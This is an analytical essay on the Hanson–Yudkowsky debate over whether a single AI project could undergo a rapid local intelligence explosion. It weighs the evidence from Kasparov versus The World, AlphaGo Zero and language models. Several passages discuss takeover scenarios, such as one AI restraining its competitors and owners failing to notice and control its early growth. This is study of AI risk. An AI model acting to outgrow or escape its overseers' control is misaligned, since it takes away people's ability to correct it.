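Yudkowsky used a 1999 chess game as evidence about how much the number of minds matters. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth master advised. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything. The World played far better than its best members could have alone, but it lost despite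 having something like 10^18 synapses (connections between neurons) to Kasparov's 10^14.

Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading The World's discussion forum during the game, while The World had no access to his thinking. This substantially weakens the evidence, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Most of the voters were also too weak at chess to contribute much, so counting all their synapses overstates the team's power.

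The game has another problem as evidence about AI. Yudkowsky attributed the result partly to the players being unable to copy skills, since nobody could turn 5,000 ordinary voters into 5,000 masters. AIs probably could copy skills, so extra AIs might be worth much more than extra people. That would narrow the gap between quantity and quality, and make Hanson's em economy of copied workers look stronger than the ranking suggests.

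Yudkowsky thought science showed the same weakness in human groups. He judged that the world had not changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. The charitable explanations are that problems got harder or that each discovery has to wait for the one before, and either would also limit an AI spread over more computers. He preferred less flattering explanations, such as bad funding decisions and old scientists who never change their minds, which an AI might avoid. He conceded that he saw most fields only from a distance and that the sociology of science was not really his subject. This is a weak basis for choosing an explanation, and his conclusion about how well an AI would scale depends on that choice.

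This step matters because Yudkowsky used it to argue that an AI would have to match far less computing power than humanity's total. Seven billion people, with 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals a second, perform about 10^26 operations a second. An AI that had to match this would need a gigantic computer. But most people are not scientists, most scientists do not work on AI, and those who do have to sleep, teach and repeat one another's work. After these deductions, Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to the problem, though he gave no final figure.

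### Whether one project keeps the gains

Even very high returns would not produce a local takeoff if everyone shared them. Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply adopt what others had already discovered. Hominids did pull away from chimpanzees, because their useful genes never reached the chimpanzee population. The question is whether AI projects will be more like countries or more like species. He described the two extremes:

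| | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Small | Very large |
| Designs | Too different to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade freely |
| Discoveries | Secret | Sold or published |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own work | Everyone else's work |
| Projects that fall behind | Fall further behind | Catch up by copying |
| Result | One AI can restrain its competitors | Much trade and no central control |

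Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mostly because he expected high returns to outweigh everything else. He gave an extreme example, which he did not think plausible: if a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no competitor would find it in that time. He was also impressed by how incompatible AI designs were in 2013. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and Hanson had argued that successful designs would become more alike. Together, these points had moved Yudkowsky significantly towards thinking that the shared scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

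In his local scenario, a lead of seven days grows into an unbridgeable gap. Whether this can happen depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two projects follow the same curve seven days apart, and the leader's ability rises as 1/(T − t), heading for infinity on day T. The leader's advantage is then

(T − t + 7)/(T − t),

which is twofold a week before T and eightfold a day before. If growth is exponential, the advantage never changes. With a doubling every three months, as in Ord's example of a minimum time for each round, seven days are worth about 5%. So Yudkowsky needs growth that stays faster than exponential for long enough, and followers who cannot copy the leader.

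Hanson does not seem to have answered the 2013 report at length. His comment on the draft is short, and the debate book ends with Yudkowsky's chapter. He returned to the general question in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which also took a local intelligence explosion seriously. Hanson asked how one small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world, which was already trying as hard as it could. He argued that if better software helps to write better software, it does so for everybody, and that a project that keeps its discoveries secret gives up the revenue from selling them. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and using it to rule the city.

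This seriously challenges the seven-day lead, because a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would normally start behind everyone else. Yudkowsky has to answer that the world uses its resources very badly, which again relies on his doubtful deductions from 10^26.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* adds a long list of objections, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Hanson wrote, among other things, that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He thought the local scenario resembled the plot of a supervillain comic. The list is very compressed, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cited gave much weaker support than his wording suggested.

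Hanson raised secrecy again in 2023 as one of several objections to a local explosion. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his point that the leading project would have to stop others from using its key innovation throughout the explosion. The post replies that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch. A commenter points out that the AI becomes superintelligent only after the explosion, so its later powers cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Those powers also cannot explain secrecy, because something else has to keep the innovation from leaking while the AI is still weak.

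In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all using AI widely in their own research, which looks more like Yudkowsky's global scenario than like one hidden breakthrough. But knowing how many months apart they are would not be enough to tell which scenario is right, because a steady gap in time is compatible with both. On the accelerating curve above, the follower stays seven days behind while the leader's advantage grows from twofold to eightfold. Evidence for a local takeoff would have to be a gap in ability that keeps widening.

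## Whether AlphaGo Zero is evidence about general AI

In 2016 and 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AI progress at the board game Go was already evidence for a local takeoff. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a series of Go programs called AlphaGo. In about two years, they went from beating a European champion to playing far better than any human. Hanson replied that a program for one game is weak evidence about an AI that could do most of the world's work.

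### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A game takes about 200 moves, with hundreds of legal moves at many turns, so no computer can search every continuation. The first AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind first trained the move network on expert human games. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

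In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. Its single network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates who will win. The program then searches ahead, following 1,600 lines of play for each move. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The moves it explores most often get the highest probabilities in a new list, π, which is usually much better than p. The program plays a whole game in this way, and the result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce

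(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss function is small if the network predicted the winner, and the second is small if its proposed moves matched the results of the search. The third discourages large network weights. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. The program never changes its own learning method, so this feedback loop isn't recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

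AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

Yudkowsky's summary of the paper is misleading in two places. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but this was the hardware for playing a match. Training used 64 graphics processors just to adjust the network, and the practice games needed more machines. At 0.4 seconds a move and 200 moves a game, those games take

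4.9 million × 200 × 0.4 seconds ≈ 392 million seconds,

or about 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at a time.

AlphaGo Zero still used tree search and dropped only the random playouts to the end of the game. Yudkowsky also contrasted the old tree search with a single network that selects moves, which makes it sound as if AlphaGo Zero no longer searched. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the final version scored 5,185 with search. Its network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui.

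### The first exchange over Go

Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the Lee Sedol match, that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. So far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs. In 2008 he had pointed out that AI projects did not trade parts, and Hanson had answered that they would once AI improved. By 2016 it had improved, but Yudkowsky saw no more trade than before. He noted, however, that DeepMind had reused a well-known search method and published its own design, both of which fit Hanson's expectation that useful ideas spread.

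Hanson replied in a blog post the same year. He agreed that a small, secretive team can sometimes transform a product with one innovation, but he thought most value comes from many small improvements, mainly made during detailed practical work. A nation combines the products of many teams, so it grows more steadily than a single firm, and it would hurt itself badly if it stopped sharing with other nations. Hanson compared the scope of a Go program to that of one product, and the scope of an AI with near-human ability at almost every useful mental task to that of a nation's economy. He therefore thought that even a large jump in Go was not obviously unusual for software.

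Hanson said he would be persuaded otherwise by a formal dataset of software projects and innovations in which some class of AI programs had unusually broad uses and unusually lumpy gains. People could use such data to estimate the chance that one small team would come to own most of the value of general AI. He thought that chance was above zero but had received too much attention.

Two game programs give a small example of what such data might look like. A commenter on Hanson's post described the program that had recently beaten the best human player of Arimaa, another board game. It had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. Two changes contributed about 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and many contributed less. This is the pattern Hanson expected. In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points, and that merging the two old networks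 into one added about 600 more. Each of these changes added more points than the Arimaa program gained in the whole year. Progress in Go was lumpy, but the newer type of network came from published research on image recognition, so one of the two biggest lumps was available to everybody.

### The four claims of the 2017 post

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as further evidence for his side. He argued in particular that centuries of human Go knowledge had proved unnecessary, since DeepMind discarded all of it and built a better player. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind would prevent rapid gains in AI.

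The paper supports this up to a point. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games, and although it became better at predicting experts' moves, the self-taught player beat it within a day. But discarding human knowledge accounts for only a small part of the improvement. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. The ratings were:

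| Version | Human knowledge | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Only the rules and the board's symmetry | 5,185 |

About three quarters of the gain from the first of these versions to the last came while the programs still used human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of that knowledge, including standard corner sequences, before it began choosing its own variations more often. Playing well still required a great deal of knowledge about Go, but people no longer had to supply it.

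Yudkowsky also claimed that a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, when on Hanson's view it should have needed parts from many specialised companies. He stressed that in two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond professionals' reach, without improving their own design. He had based most of his case for foom on self-improvement, but now thought that something like foom could happen without it. Finally, he argued that reality had been more extreme than his own position. He had not predicted AlphaGo, and had lost money betting against such fast progress.

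Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if even general AI had to develop slowly, one domain at a time, progress in Go would not have happened the way it did. He suggested that Hanson's side might now fall back on the new assumption that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI could learn only slowly.

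This assumption is more reasonable than Yudkowsky made it sound. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, listed the features that make Go suitable for this method: both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, the legal moves are limited, and the rules define a winner. Few jobs have these features. Another commenter pointed out that people who have never been to China can't work out the facts about it from personal experience, so a general AI would have to get most of its knowledge from people.

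### Hanson's reply and the test he accepted

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool of the kind computer scientists had been adding for decades. Computers sort lists better than any human, and linear regression, a basic statistical method, makes better predictions than people do. These tools are also simple and superhuman, but they have not brought anyone close to human-level AI. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is usually managing that complexity. Hanson expected researchers to find more such tools, but he doubted that simple tools would ever be enough, so he did not think finding the last one would let a team outgrow the rest of the world.

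A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero had removed complexity, because earlier Go programs combined many handcrafted parts and this one did better with a single central method. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was still only the difference between having N simple tools and N + 1. He compared it to a big terror attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. But every day without an attack is slight evidence that they are becoming rarer, and the whole record may show no change.

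The analogy is fair, but it means the record has to include the other big attacks. Another commenter counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth success of its kind, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari game playing.

A commenter called jprwg, who leaned towards Hanson, made the most useful suggestion. jprwg said that either a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or long-run data showing AI systems gaining ability without gaining complexity, would be strong reason to move towards Yudkowsky's view. Hanson agreed that this kind of evidence would be the most relevant.

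Complexity is hard to measure, however. One participant proposed the size of the finished program as a crude measure, but added that training data must also count to some extent. Otherwise a programmer could call almost any complicated program "data" and count only the short program that runs it. Practice games are the easiest data to obtain, since AlphaGo Zero could generate them from the rules.

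### How far the result should move anyone

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the result was on one view than on the other. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(result if Yudkowsky is right) / P(result if Hanson is right).

When Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the chance of a sudden takeoff by one AI in 2008, Hanson's estimate was roughly 1% and Yudkowsky's roughly 10%. If AlphaGo Zero was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, Hanson's estimate would rise to about 2% and Yudkowsky's to about 18%. The result would have to be 99 times as probable on Yudkowsky's view to bring Hanson to even odds.

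Even a ratio of two seems generous. Hanson's view allows for large jumps in single products, so it did not make a superhuman Go program improbable. Yudkowsky's view did not make one very probable either, as his lost bet shows. His remark that reality was more extreme than his position is therefore weaker support for that position than it sounds, because a result that surprises both sides favors only the side it surprised less.

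It is also unclear how surprising the result was. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate, so the first AlphaGo was early. But just before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Yudkowsky remembered a figure of about 20%, which he attributed to superforecasters, the people with the best records. Most of the surprise probably came in January 2016, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero was less of a shock, because top professionals had already lost 60 games in a row to AlphaGo Master, and Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2016 that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was suggesting training a program from scratch next.

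### What language models add

In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. The new program, AlphaZero, beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after less than a day of training. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish. On equal hardware, Stockfish might have played as well. MuZero followed in 2019 and learned to plan without a built-in copy of the rules. The method worked beyond Go, but its successes were still mostly in games.

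DeepMind's other well-known systems relied more on human examples or separate components than AlphaGo Zero did. Its StarCraft program began by imitating human players, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, had between four and nine modules, depending on how one counts them.

Language models are a much better test than AlphaGo Zero because they do many different things. When Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post some years later, he thought that much of it also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used a standard design, the transformer, and beat many specialised programs without being trained for those tasks. GPT-3 was substantially better than GPT-2, mainly because it was bigger, though specialised systems still beat it on many tasks.

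This fits the "bitter lesson" that the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in a 2019 essay. *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (Buchanan, 2026) is about that essay. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the problem. His argument counts against hand-built stores of facts like Cyc, which Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2008, but it also counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's belief in deep insights. If much of the progress comes from scaling up the same design, competitors can see what to do and need mainly money and chips.

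The test that Hanson accepted therefore has a mixed result. In Yudkowsky's favour, the core of a language model is simple, and the same design now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, which used to take separate systems. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed none. If training data counts as complexity, these systems have gained a great deal of it. Developers then add search tools, training on human ratings, and software that lets a model run programs and check its work. Hanson was right that broad ability needs a vast amount of detailed content, but wrong to expect that people would have to assemble most of it piece by piece, since a general learning method can absorb it in months.

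Hanson's estimate of the timing has fared worse. He wrote in 2017 that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent of October 2025 produced work at least as good as a human professional's on only 2.5% of them. But AI has advanced quickly since. Anthropic estimates that AI was doing 26% of the company's model research in August 2026. This research is a small part of the economy, but it is varied and skilled work, and such fast progress is hard to reconcile with a timeline of centuries.

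Language models are also evidence against a claim Yudkowsky made in 2016. He wrote that an AI is either far stupider or far smarter than a person, with little time in between, and joked that Go programs had been level with the best humans for a week in late January. Language models have been in between for years, doing better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that AI based on deep learning, which trains large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. In the same discussion he distinguished this progress from foom, saying that an AI might improve a great deal through more computing power and longer training, and only later reach the point where it quickly makes itself superintelligent. This is consistent with what he had said about AlphaGo, but it also means that years of rapid progress without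 a foom are not evidence against his view. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, thought it misleading to say that reality had gone further in Yudkowsky's direction. The commenter's own description, that deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways, seems fairer. Yudkowsky's conclusions have changed little. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two thirds of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, tell the story that he and others had told between 2005 and 2008.

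Hanson has also kept his main conclusion, and in 2023 he was still raising the problem of secrecy. His mistake about timing does not affect that argument, because AI can advance very fast in many companies at once. The history of language models supports him. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, a competitor, used it to build GPT-2 and GPT-3.
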